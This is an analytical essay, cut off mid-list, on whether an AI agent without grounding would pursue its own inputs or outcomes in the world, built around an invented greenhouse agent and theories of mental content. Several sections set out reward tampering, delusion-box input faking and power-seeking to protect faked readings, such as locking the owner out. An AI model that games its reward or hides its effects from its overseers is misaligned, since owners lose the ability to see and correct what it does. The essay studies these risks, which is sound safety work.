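# Would an AI without grounding pursue its own inputs instead of the world?

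## Goals about inputs and goals about the world

An artificial agent can have a goal about something in the world, or a goal about the signals that measure it. The difference is usually invisible because a good signal rises and falls with the thing it measures. It matters for AI safety because a system that pursued only its own signals might treat the rest of the world quite differently from one that pursued an outcome in the world.

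The distinction is older than AI. Philosophers of mind have long asked why seeing a chair across the room is an experience of the chair and not of the reflected light or the pattern of firing in the retinas. Many AI systems, especially language models, learn from text and never handle the things it describes. If nothing connects their internal states to outside objects, a connection usually called grounding, perhaps their goals cannot be about outside objects either. One hopeful view is that a system without grounding would pursue its own inputs and mostly leave the world alone.

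### The greenhouse

Take an invented case. A computer program controls the water valve in a greenhouse, and its owner wants it to keep the soil in one bed moist. Four links run from the soil to the program's score:

1. The soil is moist.
2. A probe in the soil gives a reading.
3. A cable carries the reading to the agent as a number.
4. A short piece of code computes a reward from that number: high if the number is in the range the owner chose, low otherwise.

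After some weeks of trial and error, the program reliably opens the valve when the bed starts to dry out. Its goal could be moist soil, a certain reading on the probe, a certain number from the cable, or a high reward. As long as the valve only waters the bed, an agent with any of these goals would open it at the same moments, so the owner could watch for years without learning which goal the program has.

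Now suppose the owner installs a movable nozzle that can wet the probe alone. A few drops on the probe give the same reading as a soaked bed. An agent whose goal is moist soil gains nothing by wetting only the probe, but the other three agents can easily achieve their goals this way. Interference further along the chain would satisfy some of those three and not others.

| What the agent does | Soil moist? | Probe reads "moist"? | Number in range? | Reward high? |
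|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waters the bed | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Wets the probe alone | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Feeds a false number into the cable | no | no | yes | yes |
| Overwrites the code that computes the reward | no | no | no | yes |

The links can also break by accident. If the probe corrodes and sticks at "dry" while the bed is soaked, an agent that pursues moist soil should close the valve, provided it also has a camera that shows the bed, while an agent that pursues the reading has a reason to repair or tamper with the probe.

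Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) name these kinds of interference in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They contrast the observed reward, which the agent receives, with the intended reward, which would encourage the task its designers had in mind. Reward tampering is inappropriate influence on the process that produces the observed reward. Overwriting the code is tampering with the reward function. Wetting the probe or faking the number leaves the function unchanged but corrupts the information that goes into it. Ring and Orseau had earlier described this second problem with their "delusion box", a device through which an agent rewrites its own observations. People also call much of this wireheading, an older and looser term.

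The published example most similar to the greenhouse is in *Environmental goals*, an article on Arbital, a wiki about AI alignment. The designers want an apricot on a plate, and a human observer presses a reward button on seeing one. The agent could fool the observer with an easily made fake apricot. It could also seize the button, change how a press affects its own inputs, or take over the reward channel.

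The same article states the difficulty as a toy problem. Let the variables E₁ to Eₙ describe the environment, with E₁ as the outcome people want (for the greenhouse, moist soil), and let R be the reward. During training the designers restrict the agent's actions so that only E₁ to Eₘ vary and the rest stay at zero. Within those limits R = E₁, so the agent gets reward exactly when the soil is moist. Later the designers remove the restrictions. Some non-zero values of the remaining variables, such as a wet nozzle or a spliced cable, now produce reward while E₁ is 0, and do so more easily than watering does. Everything that happened in training fits "pursue E₁" and "pursue R" equally well. The Arbital article predicts that an agent under current methods would learn watering first and the shortcuts later. This assumes that the agent keeps learning once the shortcuts are available. If its training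 stopped before the nozzle arrived, the toy problem alone doesn't tell us what it would do.

Language models raise the same difficulty. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that pursues the judgement of its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, with a model that pursues what its developers intend. The two act identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. More varied training may not help, because a model that correctly anticipates its grader collects high reward throughout, leaving training nothing to correct. To distinguish the two goals, the researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents that implied opposite grader preferences, then checked whether the copies behaved differently.

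### Rewards and observations

The greenhouse program is what AI researchers commonly call an agent, a system that receives observations from its surroundings and produces actions that affect those surroundings. An observation is the data that reaches the agent at a given moment, here the number from the cable. The reward signal is the number that scores the agent's behaviour. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which an algorithm adjusts the system toward behaviour that brings more reward.

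Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, requires somewhat more for a system to have a goal. On this account, a thermostat and an image classifier have functions but not goals, because neither has the right history of learning. The classifier does learn, but its answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next, so it cannot learn to do one thing for the sake of a later one. The greenhouse program can learn this, since it opens the valve because of the readings that follow minutes later.

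How it learns this is worth seeing in detail. One standard method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each step it moves that estimate in the direction of

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the reward that has just arrived, γ is a discount on later rewards, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the new state. If opening the valve leads to a state from which good scores follow, the estimate for opening the valve goes up, and over many repetitions credit passes back along the whole sequence of actions. No term in the expression stands for soil. In the greenhouse, s is a record of numbers from the cable, and R is a function of the same numbers.

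The essay *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes a success metric, which someone uses to grade behaviour, from a target state, which the agent is trying to reach, and points out that agents mostly acquire their target states by learning. In the greenhouse, reward is the success metric by construction, but the finished program may not have learned to pursue it.

Much of the theory nonetheless defines the goal in terms of inputs. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which proposes a formal definition of machine intelligence, counts the reward as part of what the agent perceives and makes maximising it the agent's one fixed goal. The definition leaves open what causes the reward, so the same goal can be used for any task. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) treats goals as preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and remarks that such goals make no reference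 to the environment. Suppose a split pipe in a second greenhouse sends all the water onto the probe and leaves the bed dry. If the valve settings and the numbers from the cable are the same as in the first greenhouse, the program's histories are also the same, and no preference over them can favour the greenhouse with the living plants.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) similarly observes that, in engineering practice, a reinforcement learning system typically counts as reasonable if its reward signal and actions have a fixed connection to things outside it, whatever its other internals mean. All of these are choices about how to model or specify an agent. They make input-directed goals easy to write down, but they do not show that a trained system cannot have other goals.

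### Content and grounding

In philosophy, the content of a mental state is what the state is about. Content helps determine whether a belief is true and whether a desire is satisfied (*Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004). The content of a goal is therefore whatever would have to happen for the agent to achieve it.

Distal content is about a thing out in the world, and proximal content is about something closer to the representation in the causal chain. In *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, Garson gives the example of a mental representation that could mean "there's a cow" or "there's a cow-shaped retinal impression". Cows cause the representation by causing the impressions, so causation alone doesn't determine which of the two it means. The distality problem is to explain what does. In the greenhouse, the soil is the distal candidate,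 and each later link is more proximal than the one before it.

A goal is world-directed if only a state of things outside the agent's inputs can satisfy it, and input-directed if some state of the agent's own observations or reward satisfies it, whatever the world is like. Moist soil is a world-directed goal, while the number the agent receives and the reward are input-directed goals. The probe's reading is, strictly speaking, also a world-directed goal, because the probe is equipment in the greenhouse and a false number on the cable would not satisfy an agent that pursued the reading itself. But that goal concerns only a very small part of the world, and achieving it doesn't help the plants.

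Grounding is whatever connects a system's internal states to the things in the outside world that they are about, such as perception, action or causal history. The modern discussion goes back to Stevan Harnad, who in 1990 imagined a system that knows no language trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every entry leads only to more symbols. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) distinguishes five kinds of grounding. Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing it stands for. Sensorimotor grounding connects it to perception and movement, relational grounding connects words to other words, and epistemic grounding connects words to stored knowledge. Communicative grounding is the shared understanding that speakers work out in conversation. The argument about goals depends on referential grounding, because a goal about soil requires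 some internal state that stands for soil.

Researchers disagree about whether language models have referential grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some of them do, particularly after training on human feedback, and that a body or a camera is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, argues that they have at most a derivative kind of reference, inherited from the human practices that left traces in their training text. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that the models get around the grounding problem without solving it, because they rely on text that people have already given meaning. According to the paper, a model can't add to that meaning but can lose some of it by making things up.

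These disagreements make "lacks grounding" ambiguous. The greenhouse program's probe gives it more contact with soil than a text-only language model will ever have. Yet the program may contain nothing that represents soil, while the language model may have a great deal of internal structure related to it.

### Beliefs, goals and effects

Three questions about an agent are easy to run together:

- What are its beliefs about?
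- What is its goal about?
- What would its behaviour bring about?

Suppose the greenhouse agent has an excellent world model, meaning an internal model of how its surroundings work, including things it cannot observe directly, such as roots, pumps, evaporation and the owner's habits. Suppose also that its goal is for the number from the cable to be in range. The agent can wet the probe even though it correctly predicts that this will leave the bed dry, because its goal is about its inputs rather than the world its beliefs describe. A language model's knowledge of soil, or of anything else, is therefore weak evidence about what the model pursues.

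The content of a goal also does not determine its effects. The same agent may predict that the owner will notice the wilting tomatoes and take the nozzle away. Everitt and colleagues define an agent as having an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its observed reward. Locking the greenhouse door could meet that definition, and so could hiding the tomatoes from the owner or stockpiling batteries for the probe. These are small examples of power-seeking, which means acquiring resources, control or protection from interference because they help with almost any goal. The agent's actions would affect the door and the owner even though its goal concerns only a number. An agent that pursues moist soil might only open a valve, although in a drought it might also drain the neighbour's well.

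A system harms people through what it does, so the contents of its beliefs and goals matter to safety only as far as they help predict its behaviour.

### The argument in two steps

The hopeful line of thought runs from grounding to goals and from goals to behaviour:

1. A system that lacks grounded reference to outside objects will have input-directed goals. It will pursue states of its own observations or reward, because nothing in it could make a goal be about anything further out.
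2. A system with input-directed goals is less likely to seek power in the world than a system with world-directed goals, because it can get what it pursues by changing its inputs.

Two versions of the step from goals to behaviour don't mention grounding. *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence* reports that the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach tweeted, tongue in cheek, that no superintelligent AI will bother with a task "harder than hacking its reward function". *The Lebowski Theorem*, an essay that tries to put the idea as charitably as possible, considers an AI whose task is to maximise smiles. The AI could turn the solar system into tiny smiling faces, but feeding pictures of smiles to its own cameras would be quicker and less risky. Someone could accept this point about shortcuts without having a view on whether language models refer to anything.

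Either step can fail while the other holds. Suppose faking the inputs does satisfy an input-directed agent, so the greenhouse program wets its probe and then does nothing more. This offers no reassurance about systems without grounding if they can have goals about soil. Such systems might also have no goals at all, as Butlin holds of language models that have learned only to predict the next word. Now suppose instead that lack of grounding does confine goals to the inputs. The program may still wet its probe and then lock the door to protect the reading. Even if both steps hold, they apply only to systems that lack grounding. They don't settle what a grounded system would pursue, since an agent that understands soil perfectly can still pursue the probe's reading.

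The second step is a comparison ("less likely"), so a single story about a locked greenhouse cannot refute it. An agent that pursues moist soil might also lock the door, to keep out anyone who would turn off the water. The step would be weaker if there were reason to think that agents with input-directed goals would lock doors about as often as agents with goals about the world, or that they have more to gain by it.

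## The case that goals without grounding stop at the inputs

The two-step argument combines ideas from different literatures. Philosophers who study distality mostly want to explain perception in toads and people, and the Lebowski essays are about machines that take shortcuts whether or not their words refer to anything. Still, the ideas fit together reasonably well. If it is hard to explain how a brain state comes to be about a cow, given the light and nerve activity between them, it should be harder to explain how a program could have a goal about soil when its only contact with soil is a stream of numbers.

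### The cow and the retina

On the simplest theory of content, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the crude causal theory, a mental representation is about whatever reliably causes it. When someone sees a cow, the cow-shaped impression on the retina causes the resulting representation at least as reliably as the cow does, so the theory gives no reason to think the representation is about the cow rather than the impression. Garson remarks that nobody accepts the crude theory, but that more refined theories have the same problem.

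Mistakes are also a problem for the view that a representation is about whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing along a street and takes it for a cat. On this view, the paper is part of what the representation is about, so the person has made no mistake. The same problem arises in the greenhouse when the probe sticks at "dry" although the bed is soaked. The program is wrong if its internal state means "the soil is dry", but right if it means "the probe reads dry". Solving the distality problem would require finding a fact that makes one of these descriptions correct.

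Most of the refined theories appeal to functions for that fact. On one version of teleosemantics, a state is about the thing that some mechanism has the function of responding to by producing that state. Mechanisms get their functions from their history. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because hearts spread as a result of their pumping, not their thumping noise. A common example is a group of cells in the toad's midbrain, labelled T5(2), that fire when a worm goes past. The toad's visual system has the function of making these cells fire in response to worms. But it does so by making them fire in response to worm-shaped patterns on the retina, so it has that function too.

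### More than one route

Fred Dretske's 1986 answer begins with ocean bacteria. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, some contain tiny magnets that steer them toward magnetic north and so down into mud with little oxygen, where they can survive. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their deaths. If the magnets' function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, they misrepresented it. But their function could equally well be to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, and in that case they worked perfectly. Dretske accepted that an organism with a single way of detecting something has "no clear and unambiguous capacity for misrepresentation".

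An organism might instead have two ways of detecting a distant object F. F produces a stimulus S₁ at the eye and a stimulus S₂ at the ear, and either one is enough to switch on the internal state R. It would be arbitrary to say that R represents S₁, because S₂ produces it just as well, and equally arbitrary to choose S₂, whereas F is common to both cases.

A hypothetical greenhouse shows how much the extra routes change. Suppose a bed is dry half the time, its one sensor is right 90% of the time, and the program goes into state R whenever the sensor reads "dry". R then matches the sensor every time and the soil 90% of the time. If the bed instead has three such sensors, with independent errors, and R follows the majority, R matches the soil 97.2% of the time but any particular sensor only 91% of the time. R now matches the soil better than it matches any single sensor, but it still matches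 the combined condition "at least two sensors read dry" every time.

Dretske saw that someone could still insist that R is about a disjunction of stimuli, "S₁ or S₂", rather than F. He replied that some creatures can learn new ways to detect F. Garson's example is a kangaroo rat that recognises rattlesnakes by sight and by sound and can learn to treat a smell as another sign of one. Any list of stimuli offered as the content of the rat's snake-state may be out of date once the rat learns another sign, while the snake stays the same.

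Barry Loewer objected that learning ends at death, when the list of stimuli that ever triggered the state is complete and a finite disjunction covers them all. Dretske could appeal to routes the animal might have learned, but Loewer was unsure that this would work. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, also argues that the appeal to learning fails to secure the possibility of misrepresentation. Garson thinks Dretske should have said that the rats share a mechanism for responding to whatever stimuli their learning happens to recruit, and that no mechanism common to the species has the function of responding to one particular list.

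That is a better answer, although "whatever stimuli the learning recruits" might itself describe something proximal. The natural reply is that the rat recruits those stimuli because they accompany snakes. If an artificial agent recruits new signals for some other reason, that reply may not apply.

### Worms, toads and constancy

Karen Neander's solution doesn't require several routes. A stream of light, a retinal pattern and activity in the optic nerve connect the worm to the firing of the toad's T5(2) cells. Each stage in this chain carries information about earlier stages but not later ones, so the retinal pattern carries information about the worm, but not the reverse. Neander connects this asymmetry to natural selection. Evolution favoured toads that responded to certain retinal patterns because this was a means of responding to worms, not the other way round. So the content is the worm,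 or more exactly, a small elongated object moving parallel to its longest axis, since Neander thinks the toad represents only visible features.

Peter Schulte argued that Neander's rule picks out causes too far from the senses. Suppose insects turn red when they eat potassium, and toads, which need potassium, evolved to snap at red insects as a way of getting it. Since redness carries information about potassium, the rule seems to imply that the toad sees a potassium-rich snack, although Neander wanted perception to stop at surfaces.

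Schulte's own theory relies on constancy mechanisms, which keep a perception stable while the stimulation changes. For example, white paper looks white in both sunlight and a dim room. Balthazar quotes another of Schulte's examples in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, in which a toad looks at a worm-like object 1 cm high. The object's image on the retina is 2° high when the object is far away and 32° when it is very close, but the toad's T5(2) cells fire in both cases. No single retinal pattern is the normal cause of the firing, so Schulte concludes that the object is the only external candidate left for that cause.

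Two more conditions narrow down the remaining candidates. Under the naturalness condition, the content is the least disjunctive of the normal causes, which rules out "this retinal pattern or that one or that one". If several equally natural causes remain, the content is the nearest one, under the immediacy condition. The toad in the potassium story therefore sees a red speck.

Garson has three objections. First, constancy mechanisms are only one way of turning many different stimuli into one internal state, typically within a single sense such as vision, and Dretske's account already covered the general case. Schulte borrows the argument for the general case without giving a reason for restricting it to constancy mechanisms. Second, the naturalness condition gets the right result by stipulation, whereas Dretske pointed out that some animals have a learning mechanism that prevents the problem.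 Third, the potassium story is about which property of the insect the toad represents, not about distality, since everyone agrees that the toad represents the insect.

Schulte could reply to the first objection that the theory only concerned perception. Garson grants this but counts generality as a virtue. In *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, Schulte (2022) answers that the criticisms fail. The first objection matters most for artificial agents. A system that deals only in text would have little hope of distal content if that required something like size constancy in vision, but it might have it if many routes to one state are enough.

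### The greenhouse agents

The original greenhouse program has one probe, and one kind of number triggers the internal state that makes it open the valve. In Dretske's terms, it is in the same position as the bacteria. Schulte's theory is even stricter. As Balthazar presents it, a perceptual state represents something only if a constancy mechanism produces it. Philosophers dispute whether simple detectors represent anything. In *Strong Liberal Representationalism*, Artiga defends the minority view that many do.

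Neander's rule looks more promising for the program, because the number carries information about the soil. But under that rule, content also depends on what selection favoured. A worm-shaped retinal pattern doesn't feed a toad, so evolution had to favour responses to actual worms. In the greenhouse, however, the training algorithm rewards the number. If a nozzle had been available to wet the probe, using it would have brought the program as much reward as watering the bed. Training therefore favoured responses to soil only as a means to good numbers, which is the reverse of Neander's asymmetry. This is the best support the theory of content offers for the first step.

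This argument has a weakness, because the owner did some of the selecting as well as the algorithm. The owner wrote the reward code because the number tracks the soil, and would have got rid of a program that let the tomatoes die. In Nicholas Shea's theory, also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, functions can come from a designer as well as from selection or learning. If the owner's purposes count, the program's states may have a function that concerns soil.

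A second greenhouse program has a probe, a camera pointed at the leaves and a scale under the bed. Any of the three can put it into its "dry" state, so the content of that state can't be "the probe reads dry". But the content also depends on how the program came to use the sensors. Balthazar points out that a capacity for constancy does nothing to determine content if a species' ancestors only ever met one kind of stimulus, because that stimulus was then present every time selection acted. Likewise, if the camera never affected the program's behaviour in training, it gives no reason to think that training favoured a response to soil.

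Suppose next that the owner adds a microphone and the program learns that dripping from the tray means the bed is full. This looks like the kangaroo rat, but the comparison depends on why the program started using the sound. If it was trying to predict what its other sensors would report, the soil is a good explanation of why the signals are correlated. If it kept the sound only because it predicted a high score, it found a predictor of the score. The list of signals is open-ended in both cases, so the reward could still be what the signals have in common.

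If the owner hands the job to a text-only language model that sends commands to the valve, the model can read the probe's log, look up the weather, check the water bill and email a neighbour who visits. Any of these might lead it to conclude that the bed is dry. They all arrive as text, but Dretske explicitly allowed for a single sense that uses several signs of the same thing. The model can also pick up new signs, such as the neighbour's remark that the slugs have gone. Whether these routes lead to the same internal state is an empirical question. If they do, the model is better placed to represent dry soil than the program with a probe in the ground.

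The routes have to be separate. If the neighbour just copies the probe's display into the email, then the email and the log both come from the probe, and "the probe reads dry" explains them as well as dry soil does. Several routes extend content outward only as far as their first common source. For a model that learns from text, that source may sometimes be a single witness whose account everyone else copied, and in other cases it will be the event itself.

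So the argument works best for very simple systems, which have one channel and no way of acquiring another. It weakens as the number of channels grows, and a system without a body can have more than one.

### Indeterminate is not proximal

Even for the program with one probe, Dretske's view does not support the argument's first step, that an ungrounded system will pursue its inputs. He holds that nothing makes such a system's content either distal or proximal, whereas the first step makes a definite claim about what the goal is. If the program's goal is indeterminate between soil and number, the theory of content does not predict what the program will do when the nozzle arrives.

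Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, separate these two failings. Some theories leave too many candidates for what a state represents. Others choose one candidate, but choose it too close to home. Their examples of the latter are theories, due to Chris Eliasmith and Marius Usher among others, on which a state represents the thing it has the strongest statistical connection with. In Usher's version, a state R represents S if two conditions hold:

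- R is more probable given S than given any alternative to S.
- S is more probable given R than given any other representation.

This gives the determinate answer that the first step needs. In the greenhouse with one sensor, R always matches the number but only usually matches the soil, so on this account R represents the number.

These theories would imply that people, too, represent their inputs instead of the world. Part of the human brain, the fusiform face area, responds selectively to faces. Artiga and Sebastián observe that its activity will normally be more closely connected with earlier activity in the thalamus, a relay for signals from the eyes, than with faces themselves. On these theories, the face area would therefore represent what is happening in the thalamus. Artiga and Sebastián treat this as a reason to reject the theories, at least as accounts that rely on statistics alone.

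They also give an example in which most of the insects that trigger a predator's "bee" state are not bees. Droneflies are harmless insects that look like honeybees. Suppose bees and droneflies each trigger the state on 60% of encounters, and 40% of these insects are bees and 60% are droneflies. Three in five of the insects that trigger the state will then be droneflies. Yet the predator leaves the insect alone, which makes sense only if the state means something like "bee". If the meaning depended on these frequencies, killing some bees could change what the predator was thinking about, a point they make about a similar case.

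The first step is therefore hard to defend. Theories that give people distal content tend to leave the simplest machines with indeterminate content or none, while theories that would confine machines' content to their inputs would do the same to people. The argument needs a difference between machines and people that limits the machine's content to its inputs. The best candidate so far is that the machine's training rewards the signal directly.

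A word can also refer to something that is neither an input nor an ordinary object. Hilary Putnam imagined a brain that has always lived in a vat, with a computer supplying all its experiences. Its word "tree" has never had any connection with trees, but Putnam suggested that the word might refer to whatever features of the computer's program produce the brain's experiences of trees. Those features are outside the brain's inputs, so a brain that wanted more "trees" in this sense would have a goal about the world, though not about actual trees. Similarly, if a text-only model's word "soil" has no connection with soil, it could refer to something in the systems that supply the model's text. The model's goals would not be about its inputs just because they weren't about soil.

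### What would satisfy the agent

Dretske, Neander and Schulte mainly explain how a state can register facts about the world. But an agent with accurate beliefs about soil can still pursue the number, so the first step needs an account of both what an agent perceives and what would satisfy it.

The greenhouse program has a goal by Butlin's standard, because it has learned to do well over a whole episode, the stretch of activity that is scored in training. Systems trained by supervised learning, which uses examples labeled with the right answers, meet Dretske's conditions for agency but not Butlin's further condition. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* adds that systems that use a model of their environment to search ahead may even act for reasons. But for the greenhouse program, doing well could still mean either keeping the soil moist or getting a high score.

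Jamie Whyte's "The normal rewards of success" (1991) has a rule that would decide between them. Chandler (2006), in *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions*, states it formally. For a basic desire D, an outcome G is what satisfies it if:

1. D causes some action A, A causes G, and G makes D go away.
2. D's going away makes D more likely to cause A in future.

Someone who wants chocolate goes to the fridge, gets some, stops wanting it and becomes more likely to try the fridge next time. The second condition, becoming more likely to repeat the action, is needed because a glass of sour milk can also end hunger, but it doesn't make people more likely to drink another.

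The same two tests apply to the state that makes the greenhouse program open the valve. When the probe works, moist soil passes both, but only because it changes the probe's reading. Wetting only the probe also passes both, because the state goes away and the program becomes more likely to wet the probe next time. If the probe is stuck at "dry", moist soil fails, because the program keeps watering. The change in the reading passes in every case, which is the first reason to call the goal determinately input-directed.

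Whyte knew that the same rule has problems when applied to people. Someone who wants real cherries may be content with imitations that taste the same, and if a friend slips real cherries into her bag unnoticed, she goes on wanting them. Whyte's remedy was to ask what would still satisfy the person however much her perception improved. With a sharper palate, she would reject the imitations. The greenhouse program would still accept the wet probe, even with an excellent camera, as long as its reward code read only the number from the cable. Critics object that one can't tell which improvements are relevant without already knowing what the person wants. Even so, it seems useful to ask whether better information about the soil would change what an artificial agent settles for.

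Some desires can't teach a person anything by being satisfied. Someone who wants to be cremated, for example, will be dead when it happens. Whyte deals with such cases in stages, using basic desires to fix what beliefs are about, and then those beliefs to fix what the remaining desires are about. Chandler objects that this process cannot start, because on Whyte's rule the content of a belief depends on every desire it could combine with to cause an action, including desires whose content is still unknown. If Chandler is right, reinforcement provides no path from simple satisfactions to distant goals. A defender of the first step might welcome that result, but since people do want to be cremated, it probably means that the theory is incomplete.

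Some philosophers have tried to rebuild Whyte's theory with sensory inclinations as the basic desires, such as an urge for a cherry-like taste, which are satisfied by states of the agent itself. Beliefs about the world come next, then desires about the world. If this works, an agent can begin with goals about its own inputs and later acquire goals about other things.

The Stanford Encyclopedia retells a thought experiment by Paul Pietroski about creatures called kimu, which enjoy the sight of red and so climb a hill every morning to look at the sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn, and that is the only reason the trait spread. Pietroski holds that the kimu want to see red. If someone planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would hurry toward it. Ruth Millikan, whose theory ties content to what benefited the creature's ancestors, accepts that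 the kimu's mental state represents a place with fewer snorf. The flag plays the same role as the nozzle in the greenhouse example, and here the behaviour seems to support Pietroski's view.

Other accounts of desire depend on how the agent is built. *Desire's Own Reasons* reports Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's view that to desire something is for one's reward system to constitute it as a reward. The greenhouse program's reward code works on the number from the cable, so this view suggests that the program wants the number. If the code worked instead on an internal state that was about soil, the program's goal could be about soil too, which matters for agents with world models.

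David Papineau's theory supports the opposite conclusion. On this theory, the content of a desire is the effect that selection or individual learning favoured it for producing. A desire for food produces a series of effects, from bodily movement to eating, the uptake of nutrients and better chances of survival, and Papineau's rule for choosing among them favours the more immediate ones. In the greenhouse, the soil is further from the program than the number is in the chain of perception, but it comes before the number in the chain of action, because the program opens the valve, the bed gets wet, the probe responds, and only then do the number and the reward change. A preference for nearer effects would therefore favour moist soil over the number, and might favour an open valve over both.

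## The case that reward-maximising agents would fake their inputs and defend the fake

Suppose the greenhouse owner writes a new program that predicts the consequences of every action available to it and always takes the one with the highest predicted reward. Philosophers may never agree on the original program's goal, but the new program's goal is reward by definition, because the owner wrote it to maximise reward.

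Several AI researchers have argued that a reward-maximising agent would fake its inputs if it could. They accept the first step of the hopeful argument, that the agent pursues its own inputs, but attribute this to how its objective is defined, not to a lack of grounding. Some also expect the agent to act on the world to protect the fake, which would undermine the second step. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made an early version of this case about AIXI, a theoretical reinforcement learner that makes the best possible use of its data but needs more computation than any real machine could supply. According to *Delusion Box*, a short reference entry, he argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, and so would not do what its users were trying to train it to do.

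### An agent that scores its own history

In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, made the argument more precise using agents modelled on AIXI. An agent's actions a and observations o so far make up its history h. Three things then determine what it does:

- Its beliefs, ρ, give the probability ρ(o | ha) that it will observe o if it takes action a after history h.
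- Its utility function, u(h), gives each history a score.
- Its horizon function, w(t, k), sets how much the agent, deciding at time t, cares about the score at a later time k.

The agent takes the action with the highest value, which it works out from two equations (|h| is the length of the history):

v(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · v(hao)

v(h) = w(t, |h|) · u(h) + maxₐ v(ha)

The value of an action is the average value of the histories it could lead to, weighted by how likely each observation is. The value of a history is its own weighted score plus the value of the best action available next.

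These equations can represent soil through ρ, because the agent considers every computable environment that fits its history, and some of these may contain soil, pipes and an owner in complete detail. But the score u(h) depends only on the history. Designers can define utility differently, and *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends basing it on the agent's model of its environment.

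Ring and Orseau next add the delusion box. They divide the world into an inner environment, which contains everything of interest, and a box that stands between it and the agent. If the inner environment produces the observation oᵉ, the agent receives

o = d(a, oᵉ)

where d is a program that the agent itself supplies. Every action therefore has two parts, an ordinary action such as opening the valve and a program for the box to run. At first the box passes everything on unchanged. In the greenhouse, the agent could later tell it to replace the number from the cable with any other number.

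### Four agents and the box

Ring and Orseau compare four agents that differ only in their utility and horizon functions.

| Agent | What it maximises | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward that arrives as part of each observation | Yes, to set the reward to 1, the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | The chance of passing a fixed test on its observations, the sooner the better | Yes, to produce the shortest sequence that passes |
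| Prediction-seeking | The number of observations it predicts correctly | Yes, to produce a sequence it can predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | How much its observations narrow down the possible environments | Not consistently |

The reward-seeking agent may not be sure that it has a box. Let P be its probability that the box exists, and let r be the reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Ring and Orseau compare the least it can expect from trying the box with the most it can expect from not trying:

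- If it tries the box, it gets 1 if the box exists and at worst 0 if it doesn't. Trying is worth at least P.
- If it leaves the box alone, it gets r if the box exists and at best 1 if it doesn't. Not trying is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), which equals 1 − P(1 − r).

So the agent will use the box at the latest when P > 1 − P(1 − r). Collecting the terms in P gives P(2 − r) > 1, or

P > 1/(2 − r)

The threshold is about 0.53 for r = 0.1, 0.67 for r = 0.5, and 0.91 for r = 0.9. The more reward an agent already earns honestly, the surer it must be that the box exists.

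These thresholds are probably much too high, because the comparison assumes that an agent without a box would get nothing for trying and full reward for not trying. If an agent that tries and finds no box still gets r, the expected reward from trying is P + (1 − P)r, which is greater than r whenever P is above zero and r is below 1. Even at r = 0.9, a 1% chance that the box exists would be enough to make trying the better choice.

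The goal-seeking agent's test for success applies only to its observations, even when its goal is something in the world. If the goal is a ripe tomato, the agent succeeds when its observations show one. Each step of delay halves the value of success. If a faked sequence needs n observations and the honest route takes l actions, the agent uses the box that fakes its observations at the latest when P, its probability that the fake will work, exceeds 2ⁿ⁻ˡ. If three frames of a ripe tomato would pass the test and growing one takes ten steps, the threshold is 2⁻⁷, which is less than 1%.

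The prediction-seeking agent has a different reason to fake its inputs. It makes mistakes while it learns how its environment works, and it makes more of them in a more complicated environment. If it sets the box to output zeros forever, it will make no more mistakes. Ring and Orseau argue that it does this as soon as it thinks a box is more likely than not to exist.

Faking its observations doesn't help the knowledge-seeking agent. Its utility is −ρ(h), so it does best when its history was improbable beforehand and therefore rules out many environments. The agent can already predict the output of any program it writes for the box, so faked observations might confirm that there is a box, but they can't reveal anything about the environment behind it. To learn about that environment, the agent has to let real observations through.

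Strictly speaking, the knowledge-seeking agent's goal is also input-directed, since its utility depends only on its history. The agent leaves the box alone because it can't manufacture the kind of input it pursues. So an input-directed goal leads to faking only if faking the right inputs is easier than getting them from the world. The knowledge-seeking agent might still be bad for tomatoes, since it could learn a lot by flooding the bed. Ring and Orseau suggest that an agent of this kind may be the best suited to serve as a general AI, but they are judging whether it behaves as designed, not whether people would be safe around it.

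The agents that do use the box differ in how much they can still see. The reward-seeking agent receives its reward alongside other information, so it can overwrite only the reward, fixing it at 1, and still watch the greenhouse through the camera and notice the owner walking toward the fuse box. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace the observations themselves, so they can no longer see what is happening outside.

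### When the agent can die

So far the agents risk nothing by using the box, because nothing can happen to them. Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. For comparison, they introduce a survival agent, whose utility is 1 while its original code is intact and 0 otherwise. They argue that, in a special case, the best possible reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like the survival agent.

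While the original program runs, it keeps the box set to 1, so its reward is always 1. If something replaces the program, the replacement sets the box to 0. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the original code is running. Since the two agents also have the same horizon, they have the same reasons for every action.

This depends on several special assumptions:

- The agent's code can only be the original program or a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and makes the box output zeros.
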